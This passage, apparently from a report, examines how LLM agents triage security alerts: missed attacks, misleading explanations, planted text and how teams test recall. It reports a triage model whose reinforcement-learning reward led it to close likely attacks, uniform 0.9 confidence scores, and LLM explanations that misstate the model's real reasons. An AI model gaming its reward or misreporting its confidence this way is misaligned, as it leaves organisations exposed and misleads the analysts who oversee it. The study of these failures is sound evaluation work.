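The agents often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong. One design closed 98.6% of attack alerts when all its searches came back empty, but 30.3% when at least one returned records. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong name or hour. The habit can look sound because most alerts are harmless. Across the five designs, closing an alert after finding no records was right 937 times and wrong 211 times.

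Having an agent review its own verdicts made them less accurate overall. One review design corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

The researchers then built a system that treats an empty search as a gap in the evidence, requires a stronger case for closing an alert than for escalating it, and has separate agents challenge and judge the first agent's verdict. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and wrongly flagged 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. On the queue of 4,000, those rates would give a precision of about 29%. The challenge may not be why the system caught attacks that were previously missed. In a smaller test of 300 alerts, the first agent alone caught 93% of the attack alerts, the same as the full system. The full system mainly reduced false positives.

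All six systems used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, so newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. The attacks were also unusually noisy. Two kinds of website scan produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, so a team that lost 40% of those alerts would still have seen the scans.

### What is normal in this organisation

Many alerts are accurate but flag legitimate activity. At the supercomputing centre, 49% of alerts were correct matches on activity that had a business reason. For instance, a rule may flag an outdated version of Java that the organisation keeps because an old system needs it. To judge such an alert, an AI has to understand both the attack and the organisation.

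In Tsegai and colleagues' system, one agent labeled seven successful logins to the same mail account within three minutes as an attack, with a confidence score of 0.95. Its stated reason was that the logins were too close together for a person typing. A second agent flagged that a mail program reconnecting would look the same, and the system correctly closed the alert.

Missing context can also hide attacks. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a company based on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure and had LLMs decide which alerts should reach analysts. When he withheld the tables that link people, devices and services, end-to-end recall with one model, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, fell from 30% to 21%, and false positives did not fall.

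This kind of error is partly a technical integration problem, because an AI cannot use a device register it isn't connected to. But integration does not always prevent it, because some local knowledge, such as the university analysts' familiarity with students' network tunnels, is not recorded in any system.

Security teams often write local knowledge into their detection rules as exceptions that suppress alerts for harmless activity. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that these exceptions accumulate and persist. An exception that made sense when an analyst wrote it may hide an attack years later, and an AI that starts from alerts won't investigate the attack because there is no alert.

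### Unfamiliar attacks and planted text

A system that learns from past attacks may not recognise a new kind. Canale added ten types of attack to his simulation after he had tuned its detection rules. The rules caught 85% of attacks from the original types and 22% from the new ones. A more elaborate method, which combines weak signals across linked accounts and devices, caught 97% from the original types and 30% from the new ones.

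Neither method uses an LLM, but a small LLM that Canale trained to triage alerts had a similar weakness. It wrongly closed 11% of attack alerts of familiar types and 36% of those of new types. After he applied reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score for each answer, the share of new types wrongly closed rose to between 43% and 86% across six runs. A second round of ordinary training on labelled examples instead cut that share to 13%. A buyer therefore cannot assume that more training makes a model safer.

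The scoring may explain the result. The model gained a point for closing a harmless alert and lost one for closing an attack. Sending an alert to an analyst earned half a point if it was an attack and nothing if it was harmless. If the model estimates the chance of an attack at p, closing the alert scores 1 − 2p on average and sending it on scores 0.5p. Closing therefore scores higher whenever p is below 0.4, so a model that maximized its expected score would close an alert it rated 39% likely to be an attack. Canale presents this as a hypothesis because he could not observe the model's real estimates. The model reported a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, so its confidence scores also could not help identify errors.

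Unfamiliar but harmless inputs cause the opposite error. A malware classifier in the same study flagged 0.09% of harmless programs for further analysis when they came from software-building tools covered in its training, but 29.9% when they came from a set of tools that was not.

Attackers can also plant misleading text in the data an AI reads. Ndichu and colleagues list this, along with hallucination, among the risks that became prominent with LLM agents. Because attackers look for inputs that fool the AI, its record on ordinary alerts is a poor guide to how it will handle planted text.

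### Performance that drifts

An AI can become less accurate even if nobody alters it, because the alerts change as the organisation and its attackers change. Ndichu and colleagues add that researchers get inflated results if they ignore the order of events when splitting data into training and test sets, because the model may then be trained on events that happened after the ones it is tested on.

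Canale measured the effect on real malware by training a classifier on three months of data, setting it to wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless files, and running it on the following eleven months. It wrongly flagged 0.35% of harmless files in one of those months and 0.62% in another. A standard measure of how well the classifier separates malware from harmless files never fell below 0.998 out of 1, so a team watching only that number would have missed the increase. A sixfold increase in wrong flags would reduce the precision of the illustrative AI from 19% to about 4%, and analysts would have to relearn how far to trust its flags.

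Detection also became harder, as malware from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of the monthly total. Retraining every month kept recall at 96% or above.

Growth can have a similar effect. With a limit of ten false positives a day, one combination of methods could find 62% of attacks in Canale's simulated company, but only 32% when he made the company ten times larger. The larger company produced more harmless activity that could trigger false positives, but its analysts had no more time to review them.

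### What practitioners report

In 2026, 63% of practitioners surveyed by SANS reported significant shortcomings in AI, up from 45% in 2025. According to Bromiley, these mainly involve false positives, new kinds of threat and hallucination. This is roughly what one would expect from the tests. SANS also asked how many times in the past 12 months an AI security tool's guidance had led the team in the wrong direction.

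| Times misled in 12 months | Share of practitioners |
|---|---|
| Never | 32% |
| 1–5 | 23% |
| 6–10 | 20% |
| 11–20 | 13% |
| More than 20 | 9% |
| Did not know, or did not use AI | 4% |

About two thirds of respondents had been misled at least once, and 42% had been misled six times or more. Even the highest of these counts is low compared with the illustrative AI's 81 errors a day. Respondents were presumably counting the times their team followed bad advice and lost time, rather than every wrong flag. They also couldn't count undiscovered mistakes, so some of the 32% who answered "never" may have been misled without knowing it.

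Dave Shackleford, a SANS instructor quoted in the report, attributes the rise from 45% to 63% to teams using AI more, which he thinks exposed existing flaws. Tests give little reason to think that the models got worse. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini judged 75% of the 100 alerts correctly, compared with 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Wider use of AI may explain the rise in reported shortcomings, depending on whom SANS counted. If the percentages cover everyone surveyed, and only AI users reported shortcomings, then the growth in adoption from 50% to 78% more than accounts for the rise, and the share of users reporting shortcomings fell from 90% to 81%. If the percentages cover only users, then the share of users reporting shortcomings rose, and growth in the number of users is not enough to explain it.

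Bromiley does not say which respondents SANS asked. Although 22% of organisations were not yet using AI for security, at most 4% of respondents to the question about bad guidance said they did not use AI. This suggests that SANS put at least that question mainly to users. If it did the same with the question about shortcomings, the most likely causes are inexperienced new users and harder tasks.

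Security teams seem to have been moving AI towards the more difficult tasks, which it does worst. The most common use of AI was spotting anomalies in 2025 and investigating incidents in 2026. In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human*, Bromiley describes the tools as good at structured problems and weak at novel ones that depend on context.

### Why a missed attack damages trust differently

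An analyst who checks a false positive usually discovers the mistake. The checking wastes her time, but after a few weeks of it she has a fair idea of how much to trust the system's flags. When an AI closes an alert from a real attack, the alert may get no further review. The team may then not discover the mistake until the harm appears, or may never discover it.

Because attacks are rare, checking a few closed alerts reveals little about how many attacks an AI misses. The illustrative AI closes 3,901 alerts a day, 3,900 of them correctly. If it missed half the attacks instead of one in twenty, 99.7% of its closures would still be correct, and an analyst who rechecked 100 of them would probably find no mistakes. Axelsson made the same point about his imaginary detector, which was almost always right when it raised no alarm, however few intrusions it caught. Estimating how many attacks an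 AI misses therefore requires deliberate testing.

An AI that misses attacks can still seem to be doing well. When Canale let LLMs screen every alert, they cut false positives from about 33 a day to about 3, but they also left 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that earlier stages had detected (31–44%) with no alert. He counts attacks rather than alerts because an attack that triggers several alerts can still be caught if one is closed. A later design improved the incoming alerts, sent the riskiest straight to analysts and limited what the model could close. With that design, Gemini 4 left only four of 255 detected attacks with no alert.

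Many teams would have trouble telling these two designs apart because they measure the wrong things. SANS found that 45% track the time and money AI saves, but only 25% track recall, the share of real threats it catches. An AI that closes more alerts saves more time, even if some of those alerts were real threats.

Missing an attack is also worse than raising a false alarm. Ndichu and colleagues treat the damage from a suppressed attack as unlimited, whereas a false positive only takes an analyst's time. They report that filters in production typically have to miss fewer than 2% of attacks, a standard that the illustrative AI, which misses 5%, would not meet. This may be one reason most of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees rejected LLMs for detection.

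False positives erode trust gradually, and analysts can adapt, for example by discounting one kind of flag. Missed attacks are hard to notice, so trust may grow for months before a breach comes to light. The team then has to check what else the AI closed by mistake. At 3,901 closures a day, they would have about 117,000 alerts to reconsider for a single month.

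## Whether explanations let analysts judge a decision

Transparency is first on SANS's list of difficulties, and the usual remedy is to have the AI explain its verdicts. An explanation may reassure an analyst, or teach her something, without helping her judge the verdict. To help her judge, it has to look different when the verdict is wrong. Otherwise it will be equally convincing either way, and analysts will accept more wrong verdicts along with the right ones. She also has to be able to notice the difference faster than she could investigate the alert herself, or the explanation saves no work.

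### Three explanations of one login

In an example from *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025), someone tries to log in as the user jsmith to a company's virtual private network (VPN), which lets staff reach internal systems from outside. Two attempts fail, and a third succeeds 30 seconds later. All three come from the same outside address, and within about two minutes the logs record transfers of 10 MB and 50 MB from that address to an internal computer. An attacker may have stolen the password, or the real user may have mistyped it in a hotel and then uploaded some slides.

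Feature weights explain a classifier's verdict by dividing its score among the facts it used. SHAP, a widely used method, starts from the average score and gives each feature a contribution, so that everything adds up:

Score = average score + sum of the features' contributions

To find a feature's contribution, SHAP considers every order in which the classifier could learn the features, and averages how much the score changes when it learns that one. With invented numbers, the result for this login might be:

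0.79 = 0.05 (average) + 0.38 (unfamiliar address) + 0.21 (failures, then success) + 0.19 (large transfer) − 0.04 (working hours)

Weights like these can show that a classifier relies on the wrong features. If most of the score came from an irrelevant detail such as the port number, an analyst would have good reason to doubt the verdict. But the weights would be identical for an attacker and for Smith in his hotel, because the classifier receives the same inputs in both cases. Feature weights therefore cannot reveal missing context, which is a common cause of false positives.

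An LLM can give written reasons instead. It might write that repeated failures followed by a success suggest a stolen password, and that the large transfers suggest data theft. This is easier to read than a list of weights, but the second reason is wrong. The data went from the outside address to the internal computer, which is the wrong direction for theft, and an analyst would notice this only by checking the source and destination in the logs. Rastogi and colleagues make the same mistake when they list the transfers as a risk of exfiltration, the removal of stolen data.

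The same paper includes a sample of the narrative explanation it recommends, written for a different login. The sample mentions brute-force guessing, although the log shows only one failed password. It also cites a technique that uses the Windows command line, although the log comes from a Unix-like computer. Security researchers wrote or approved this text, so even people qualified to check a plausible explanation can evidently miss its errors.

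The third kind of explanation is a trail of the queries an agent ran and what each one returned. For Smith's login, an invented trail might look like this:

| Query | Result |
|---|---|
| VPN logins by jsmith, past 90 days | 58 logins, none from this address |
| Threat-intelligence records for the address | None |
| Login approvals on Smith's phone, 14:00–14:10 | No records |
| Files that reached the internal computer, 14:07–14:09 | Two presentations |

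An analyst can quickly see that the agent never checked whether Smith was travelling. She can also repeat any query that looks doubtful. The third is worth repeating because its empty result could mean either that someone got around the phone approval or that the agent searched the wrong log. Tsegai and colleagues' agents often took such results as reassurance. The trail does not show how the agent weighed its findings, and a long one may take a while to read, but the analyst can check the verdict against it.

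Commercial products tend to combine an audit trail with written reasons. Torq's *AI Security and Trust* describes the company's AI platform for SOCs as recording every decision, action and chain of reasoning in a log that nobody can edit. Software can reliably record that a query ran and what it returned, but the LLM writes its own explanation of why it ran the query, and that explanation may be wrong. Locking the log prevents tampering but doesn't make the explanation accurate.

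### Feature weights in a live security team

*Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, a March 2022 paper by Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, describes a trial of SHAP charts with a working team of 11 analysts. The charts showed the ten features that most influenced a classifier's verdict on a PDF or a macro, a small program inside a document. The researchers logged the analysts' behaviour for 36 days with an older explanation tool and 43 days with the SHAP charts. During that time the classifier triggered 2,834 alerts, and analysts promoted 17 to events that needed more work. They opened the old explanation for two of nine events and the SHAP charts for two of eight.

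According to the paper's abstract, the tool did not improve the accuracy of analysts' decisions, but the evidence for this is very weak. The researchers recorded whether analysts agreed with the classifier, not whether either was right, and analysts opened an explanation for only four events. The analysis also leaves out the 2,817 alerts that analysts did not promote, so it misses most of the triage. The finding that analysts rarely used the explanations is more convincing.

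Part of the reason was that the charts were inside a menu in a separate program, and some analysts had missed the training. But the researchers also came to think they had wrongly assumed that knowing the classifier's rationale would help with triage. The analysts had the file itself and several detection tools, which often gave conflicting results, so working out why one tool had reached its verdict was not necessarily the quickest way to judge the file. The charts used feature names such as "pdf text keyword view" and did not show which part of the file had triggered the feature, so analysts who wanted to check had to find it themselves.

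Three people who helped maintain the classifier saw more use for the charts, because their job included finding its mistakes and retraining it. Even they wanted additions, especially a figure for the classifier's confidence.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviews 37 studies of AI assistance and describes a similar pattern elsewhere. Experts in a field depend less on explanations of individual recommendations because they can judge the raw data. The studies disagree on much else, including whether explanations make people more confident or more doubtful. Ziadeh and Knoche blame this partly on vague task descriptions and too little testing with the intended users.

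### What analysts say they want

Practitioners are much keener on explanations in interviews. In *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues described four kinds of explanation to 18 security practitioners. They recruited the practitioners between November 2021 and September 2022, before LLM assistants were common.

| Kind of explanation | Thought it would help (of 18) | Had already met something similar |
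|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | 15 | 3 |
| Confidence score | 14 | 7 |
| Similar past cases | 16 | 3 |
| Highlighted history of the file or address | 16 | 4 |

Mink and colleagues' interviewees liked highlighted features nearly as much as any other kind of explanation, yet the analysts in Nyre-Yu and colleagues' study hardly looked at the ones they were given. Most of the interviewees had never used the explanations they praised, so their answers are largely guesses about how they would behave.

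Ten participants wanted to check whether the model was correct, and nine wanted to understand the security event itself. Nobody thought a confidence score would help them understand the event. Several valued past cases because they could compare a new verdict with one they already knew to be right, and some wanted those cases to be recent and from their own organisation. For Smith's login, a useful case might be a colleague's login from the same hotel last month, which a SHAP chart would not show.

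Some interviewees worried that explanations would add to their work or mislead them. One feared that a wrong explanation would persuade an analyst to dismiss a real attack. Another knew of no tool whose alerts he could act on without investigating first. This suggests he would judge an explanation by whether it shortened the investigation.

Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 SOC analysts and interviewed 24. Interviewees said that during triage they skip long explanations and feature scores, and look for known signs of an attack and what to do next. They want more detail later, when they investigate or write a report. They also want to know what a number is based on. One asked which information had produced a percentage the system displayed.

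Rastogi and colleagues conclude that no single format can serve everyone, and that explanations should start short and expand on request. This advice is sensible, but it rests on what analysts said about time pressure, which the researchers did not measure. They also describe a pilot in which people triaged ten alerts with either basic explanations or ones adapted to the analyst's role. The adapted explanations cut the average time per alert from 4.1 minutes to 3.3. People's trust matched the model's stated confidence 82% of the time, up from 64%.

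The paper doesn't report how many people took part in the pilot or how many of their verdicts were right. Matching the model's confidence is good only if that confidence indicates how likely the model is to be right, and in Canale's triage model it did not.

One of the paper's main findings is that participants were willing to accept less accurate output if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. This is more worrying than its authors suggest. One analyst argued that extra information that was right 60% of the time would still save time in about 60% of cases, but that holds only if he can tell which cases those are.

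### Whether an LLM's reasons are its real reasons

SHAP calculates its weights from the classifier's own scores, but an LLM's written explanation is more text from the same model and may not describe what produced the verdict. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites earlier research showing that a model's stated reasoning need not reflect what determined its answer, and a study of code auditing in which correct verdicts often came with fabricated or unverifiable reasons.

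Liu and Gao's own experiment shows how this could mislead a reader. They asked LLMs to look for vulnerabilities in C and C++ functions and supplied notes from a program-analysis tool. Some notes were false, either listing a missing safety check as present or an existing one as missing. Only the notes changed, so Liu and Gao could measure how much false notes changed the verdicts. Across 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations, notes that falsely listed a check as present lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. Notes that falsely listed a check as missing never significantly lowered accuracy.

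The LLMs also disputed false alarms in their written answers far more often than false assurances. Anyone who relied on those answers to reveal doubtful evidence would have had less warning about false assurances, which did the most harm. The study was about code, and the effect may differ for alerts. In the VPN example, a false assurance would be a record that wrongly listed the outside address as one of the company's offices.

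Changing the instructions to the LLM did not reliably help. It worked better to have the LLM check each note against the code in a separate step and then show it which notes it had refuted. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model. For a second model, the gain was smaller and could have been chance.

For a single alert, an analyst may not need to know how the LLM reached its verdict. If the records it cites exist and establish that Smith's account was compromised, the verdict is right however the LLM reached it. The LLM's actual reasons matter more when she decides how much to trust its next verdict. If she believes that it weighed the transfers when it actually followed a note, she will misjudge when it is likely to fail.

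A written explanation that omits a critical detail can support the wrong verdict, even if the rest of it is accurate. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Kramer and others with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that an LLM wrote without human help frequently omitted critical details or contained factual errors.

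### The cost of checking

Explanations can increase over-reliance just by making an answer more persuasive. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment with 308 people that explanations made people rely more on an LLM's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the LLM provided sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies.

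Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people skip checking an AI's answers when it takes too much effort. They tested this with mazes. A simulated AI, which was right 80% of the time, told participants which of four exits to take. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted, and the route went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

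In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50, it reduced over-reliance because following a line is much easier than solving a maze of that size. The same route written as a long list of lefts and rights was no better than no explanation. In another test, the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

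The argument carries over to alerts. Suppose that checking an explanation takes c minutes and investigating from scratch takes t. The verdict has a probability e of being wrong, and accepting a wrong one eventually costs L minutes. If the check reliably exposes errors, it is the best option when:

c < t and c < e × L

The second condition explains why explanations are likely to help more with false positives than with missed attacks. The illustrative AI in the previous section flags 99 alerts a day, about 80 of them wrongly. If each explanation takes a minute to check, an analyst can check all the flags in under two hours and catch most of the errors. The same AI closes 3,901 alerts a day, one of them wrongly. Checking those explanations would take 65 hours to find one missed attack. The cost of a serious breach might justify that effort, but few teams have the staff, so the explanations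 of closed alerts will mostly go unread.

The maze experiments also make explanations look more useful than they would be in a SOC, because the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a visibly wrong route. In a SOC, the agent can run every query correctly and report every result accurately, and still be wrong because the decisive fact was in a system it never searched. An analyst would have to notice the missing search, which is much harder than noticing a line that goes through a wall.

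The university analysts used the agent more readily once it attached screenshots. This fits the argument about effort, but cannot show whether the screenshots helped them catch more of the agent's mistakes.

### What buyers mean by transparency

Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) surveyed more than 1,500 people, according to the Cloud Security Alliance article, and 92% said they need to know how a defensive tool makes decisions before they can trust it. Most seemed to have that understanding, since 89% reported good visibility and 88% felt able to explain AI output to business leaders and regulators. Yet 74% were limiting AI until explainability improved, and only 14% let it carry out remediation without human approval, a share that fell to 9% among threat analysts.

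"Visibility" may mean only that the product displays its reasons, which almost any LLM can do. Darktrace does not report whether those reasons have ever helped anyone catch a wrong verdict.

People's trust may also depend less on understanding than the 92% suggests. In the study by Nyre-Yu and colleagues, analysts agreed with the classifier in 15 of the 16 events where it gave a definite verdict. The researchers concluded that the analysts seemed to trust the classifier, though they rarely opened its explanations. The analysts may have trusted it because it had usually been right, or they may have reached the same verdicts through their own investigation.

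Torq's figures come from a Sapio Research survey of more than 450 security leaders. In Torq's *2026 AI SOC Leadership Report Highlights* (2026), 46% chose "full transparency into AI decision-making" as something that would build their confidence, 41% chose strong privacy protections, 32% chose compliance certificates and 29% chose human control. Torq's *The 2026 AI SOC Leadership Report* (2026) calls transparency the "single biggest confidence booster". It was the most popular choice, but fewer than half of the leaders chose it, and they could evidently choose more than one option, since the four shares add up to 148%.

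When Torq asked what reduces trust, 32% named "black-box AI", behind data privacy (45%), missed threats (40%) and data governance (37%). Some of the leaders who want transparency may want to know which data the AI reads and where that data goes, rather than why it closed an alert. Leaders who worry about missed threats may get little help from explanations their analysts have no time to read.

The leaders' most common complaint about AI triage, cited by 34%, was that it needs too much human review. Torq reports that analysts spend 8.6 hours a week overseeing AI, and presents this as a welcome shift from routine work to judgement. Torq sells transparency as a feature, so it has an interest in assuming that more transparency will shorten the review. An audit trail that an analyst can check in a minute probably would, but several paragraphs of reasons that she has to verify line by line could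 make the review longer.

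## Testing whether AI decisions are correct

An explanation can help an analyst judge one verdict, but a team deciding whether to let an AI close alerts needs to know how often it is right and how many attacks it misses. Teams usually test the AI on past cases with known outcomes, then run it alongside the existing process and compare the verdicts. They also recheck a random sample of the alerts it closed and repeat the tests as conditions change. Every step has weaknesses, most of which make missed attacks look rarer than they are.

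### Cases with known outcomes

The SOC's closed tickets are an obvious source of test cases, but their verdicts record only what analysts decided at the time. If an analyst closed an alert from a real attack and nobody noticed, the archive lists the attack as harmless. An AI would then be scored as wrong for catching the attack and as correct for repeating the analyst's mistake.

Researchers who use documented attacks know more about what happened, but their labels are also imperfect. Tsegai and colleagues treated every alert that matched no documented attack event as harmless. For three of their 225 attack alerts, the same recording contains a log line labelled harmless that differs only in its time and process number. For *SIR-Bench*, one security engineer labelled each case and a second reviewed it, and they disagreed on about 8% of cases.

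Attacks are also scarce, and a perfect score on a few of them proves little. If an AI's true recall is r, its chance of catching all n attacks in a test is rⁿ. The 95% lower limit on recall is the value of r that makes this chance 5%:

Lower limit = 0.05^(1 ÷ n)

| Attacks in the test, all caught | 95% lower limit on recall |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 50 | 94% |
| 150 | 98% |

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian et al., 2026) tested five LLMs on a set of logs containing five attacks. Every model caught all five, but a model that catches only 55% of attacks could also get that result. To show that an AI misses fewer than 2% of attacks, roughly the standard for production filters, a team must test it on about 150 attacks, and it must catch every one.

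A SOC with 20 attack alerts a day would collect 150 in about a week. If only one alert in 10,000 came from a successful attack, as at the supercomputing centre, a SOC with 4,000 alerts a day would need about a year to collect that many. The attacks also have to differ from one another. An AI that recognises one alert from a website scan will probably recognise the next hundred, so 150 alerts from a single scan are closer to one test case than to 150. The 794 cases in *SIR-Bench* are likewise variations on 129 incidents.

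Many teams will therefore have to stage their own attacks. Elastic plants a realistic intrusion in a live installation of its product and gives every available model the same tasks. It records each model's queries and judges the results blind. Amazon replays the patterns of real incidents in test cloud accounts and launches the attacks from a separate account so they look external. An LLM writes variations on each incident, and Amazon's engineers reject about 15% of these variations because the attack is unrealistic or leaves too little evidence.

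The team should then tune the AI on older cases and test it on newer ones. Ndichu and colleagues suggest splitting the cases by date, with, for example, the oldest 70% for tuning and the rest for testing. The team must also not use the test cases during tuning. Liu and Gao found a way of wording a tool's notes that raised an LLM's accuracy by 18 percentage points on 83 pieces of code with misleading notes. The result looked highly significant, but they had picked the best of four wordings on the same code. On 66 new pieces, the gain shrank to about 8 points and could have been due to chance.

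### Running the AI in parallel

In parallel running, the AI judges every incoming alert but takes no action, while the existing process continues. The team then compares the two sets of verdicts. Analysts should record their verdicts before they see the AI's, or their agreement will be little evidence that the AI is correct.

Suppose the illustrative AI, which flags 99 of 4,000 alerts a day and catches 19 of the 20 attacks, runs alongside analysts who catch 17, or 85%, the low end of Amazon's estimate for tier 2 analysts. Suppose also that the attack the AI misses is one of the three the analysts miss.

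| | What the team would calculate | What really happened |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that day | 17 | 20 |
| The AI's recall | 17 of 17 (100%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| The AI's precision | 17 of 99 (17%) | 19 of 99 (19%) |

The AI appears to have perfect recall because the team counts only known attacks. The two extra attacks the AI caught look like false positives. Re-investigating every alert on which the AI and the analysts disagreed will reveal those two, but not the last attack, because both judged its alert harmless.

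The AI and the analysts are especially likely to miss the same threat when the decisive record was never logged, since they usually search the same logs. Parallel running also saves no work while it lasts. The SOCs that most need help cannot read all their alerts, so they have no human verdict to compare with many of the AI's verdicts.

### Rechecking what the AI closed

A team cannot routinely count missed attacks unless it reopens some closed alerts. The simplest method is to have an analyst investigate a random sample of them from scratch.

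Suppose a share m of the closed alerts come from attacks. The chance that n randomly chosen ones are all harmless is (1 − m)ⁿ. If the analyst finds no attacks, the 95% upper limit on m is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is very close to 3 ÷ n. The illustrative AI closes about 3,900 alerts a day, so the limits work out as follows:

| Closed alerts rechecked, no attack found | 95% upper limit on the share that are attacks | Missed attacks a day this allows |
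|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 39 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 12 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 2 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.4 |

The first row is almost useless here because the queue contains only 20 attacks a day. Even if 300 checks find no errors, the AI could still be missing every attack. An AI that closed every attack would pass a check of 300 alerts from one day about one time in five.

If the analyst checked 6,000 closed alerts and found no missed attacks, the team could be fairly confident that the AI misses no more than two of the 20 daily attacks. At five minutes a check, that would take 500 hours. The analyst would probably find a missed attack, though, because the AI in this example misses one a day, and 6,000 closed alerts would include one or two of its misses on average. If the analyst found one, the upper limit would rise to about three missed attacks a day. To show that the AI misses fewer than 2%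 of attacks, the team would need to check about 30,000 closed alerts and find no missed attacks.

These limits assume that the analyst recognises every attack she rechecks. If she recognises only 85%, they rise by almost a fifth.

Estimating recall takes far fewer checks with planted attacks than with random sampling, because every planted attack tests the AI on an attack, while nearly every random check lands on a harmless alert. If an AI catches all 30 planted attacks, the team can be 95% confident that its recall is at least 90%. The team would need about 6,000 clean random checks to learn as much. But the result applies only to attacks like the planted ones. A random sample can turn up a kind of attack that nobody thought to plant, so it is worth doing some of both.

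Reviewers can also start with the closures most likely to be wrong. Tsegai and colleagues tested common agent designs and found that 18.4% of the alerts the agents closed after empty searches came from attacks, compared with 18.0% of all alerts in the test set. The agents did no better than if they had closed alerts at random, and an analyst who rechecked 20 of these closures would almost certainly have found a missed attack. The team can use such a targeted sample to find and fix faults, but not to estimate the overall miss rate.

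### Testing again when conditions change

A test result may no longer hold when the organisation changes its logs, even if the AI stays the same. Wang and colleagues had agents investigate the same intrusions with different sets of logs. Among the attacker's actions that either set of logs could establish, the share that the agents supported with adequate citations fell only slightly without network logs, from 27.5% to 25.9%. But the agents no longer supported 35.5% of the actions they had supported with full logs. The overall share changed little because they now supported other actions that they had not supported before.

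In one case, an agent with full logs quickly found the records showing that a web server program had created a suspicious file. Without network logs, the agent queried a source that was no longer available and never found those records, even though they were still there. Some of the differences may be ordinary variation, because an LLM agent seldom investigates the same case in exactly the same way twice. But a team that watched only the total would not have noticed that its agent had stopped documenting a third of what it used to.

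Changing the model can matter far more. Tsegai and colleagues ran their redesigned triage system on the same 300 alerts with five freely downloadable models, and recall ranged from 9% to 100%. Model size did not reliably predict recall. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model, did as well as GPT-4.1, while a model more than ten times larger than Qwen3.5 9B caught only 61% of the attack alerts. A vendor may replace the model behind a product in a routine update, and customers who tested the old version would need to test again.

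Reusing planted attacks makes retesting affordable, but the team should replace some of them each time. Otherwise, it will gradually tune the AI to pass that particular test.

### What teams measure

In 2026 SANS asked practitioners how they measure whether AI is working. Bromiley reports these answers:

| What teams track | Share |
|---|---|
| Time and cost saved | 45% |
| Reduction in false-positive alerts | 41% |
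| Quality of AI-generated threat intelligence | 39% |
| Time from detection to response | 38% |
| Precision | 37% |
| Recall | 25% |
| False-positive rate | 17% |

An AI that closed all 4,000 alerts would do best on the first two measures and catch nothing.

Fewer than half as many teams track the false-positive rate as track precision, which is odd because a team has to identify the false positives to calculate either. Some respondents may have picked the term they knew. The difference matters because precision depends on how common attacks are. If attacks doubled for a week, the illustrative AI's precision would rise from 19% to 32% without any improvement in the AI, while its false-positive rate, the share of harmless alerts it flags, would stay at 2%.

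Some of the 25% who track recall may not be able to measure it. They have to estimate how many attacks nobody noticed, and SANS does not report how they do that. A team that divides the number of attacks its AI caught by the number it knows about can easily get a false 100%, as in the parallel-running example.

SANS also asked how teams validate AI output. The most common method was periodic reviews (52%), followed by incident post-mortems (49%), running AI in parallel with traditional systems (41%) and comparison with industry benchmarks (29%). Bromiley considers running AI in parallel the most rigorous of these methods for checking it in real time. "Traditional systems" may mean older detection software rather than analysts. If so, the comparison shows only where two tools differ.

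A post-mortem can uncover an alert that the AI wrongly closed, but only after someone discovers the attack another way. Some periodic reviews may include a random recheck of closed alerts, but none of the four methods necessarily does. So a team that uses all four may still have no estimate of how many attacks its AI misses.

### Benchmarks of AI investigators

A team can also look at how AI performs on published tests. In some, the AI decides whether an alert or a section of a log shows an attack, and in others it works out what an attacker did. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) is an early example of the second kind. The researchers took logs from a controlled cloud environment, mapped how the pieces of evidence in each attack were connected, and generated 7,542 questions. Each question gives the agent one piece of evidence as background and asks for another, so the researchers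 know the right answer in advance.

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tests AI agents on a harder task, finding the attacks in a database of raw Windows logs. Simbian, the company behind the test, sells AI for security operations. According to MSSP Alert, the models faced 105 attack procedures, and none reached the 50% needed to pass. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 46%, and every model missed entire categories of attack.

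| Test | Task | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SIR-Bench* | Judge cloud alerts | Caught 97% of attacks, flagged 27% of harmless cases | Amazon tested its own agent |
| Tsegai and colleagues | Close or escalate alerts | Common designs missed at least 40% of attack alerts, the redesigned one 3% | Two kinds of scan produced nearly all the attack alerts |
| Anand and colleagues | Judge stretches of system log | On one dataset, caught 5 of 5 attacks, flagged 8–80% of harmless stretches | Few attacks, models from 2025 |
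| *LEGION* | Investigate an alert | Reached 91–96% of expected findings, but 28–39% of listed indicators were wrong | Every alert came from an attack |
| Wang and colleagues | Reconstruct an intrusion | Gathered evidence for 44% of actions on average | Main results cover ten reconstructed intrusions |
| Chona and colleagues | Find attacks in raw logs | Best model averaged 46% | Simbian also sells a remedy |

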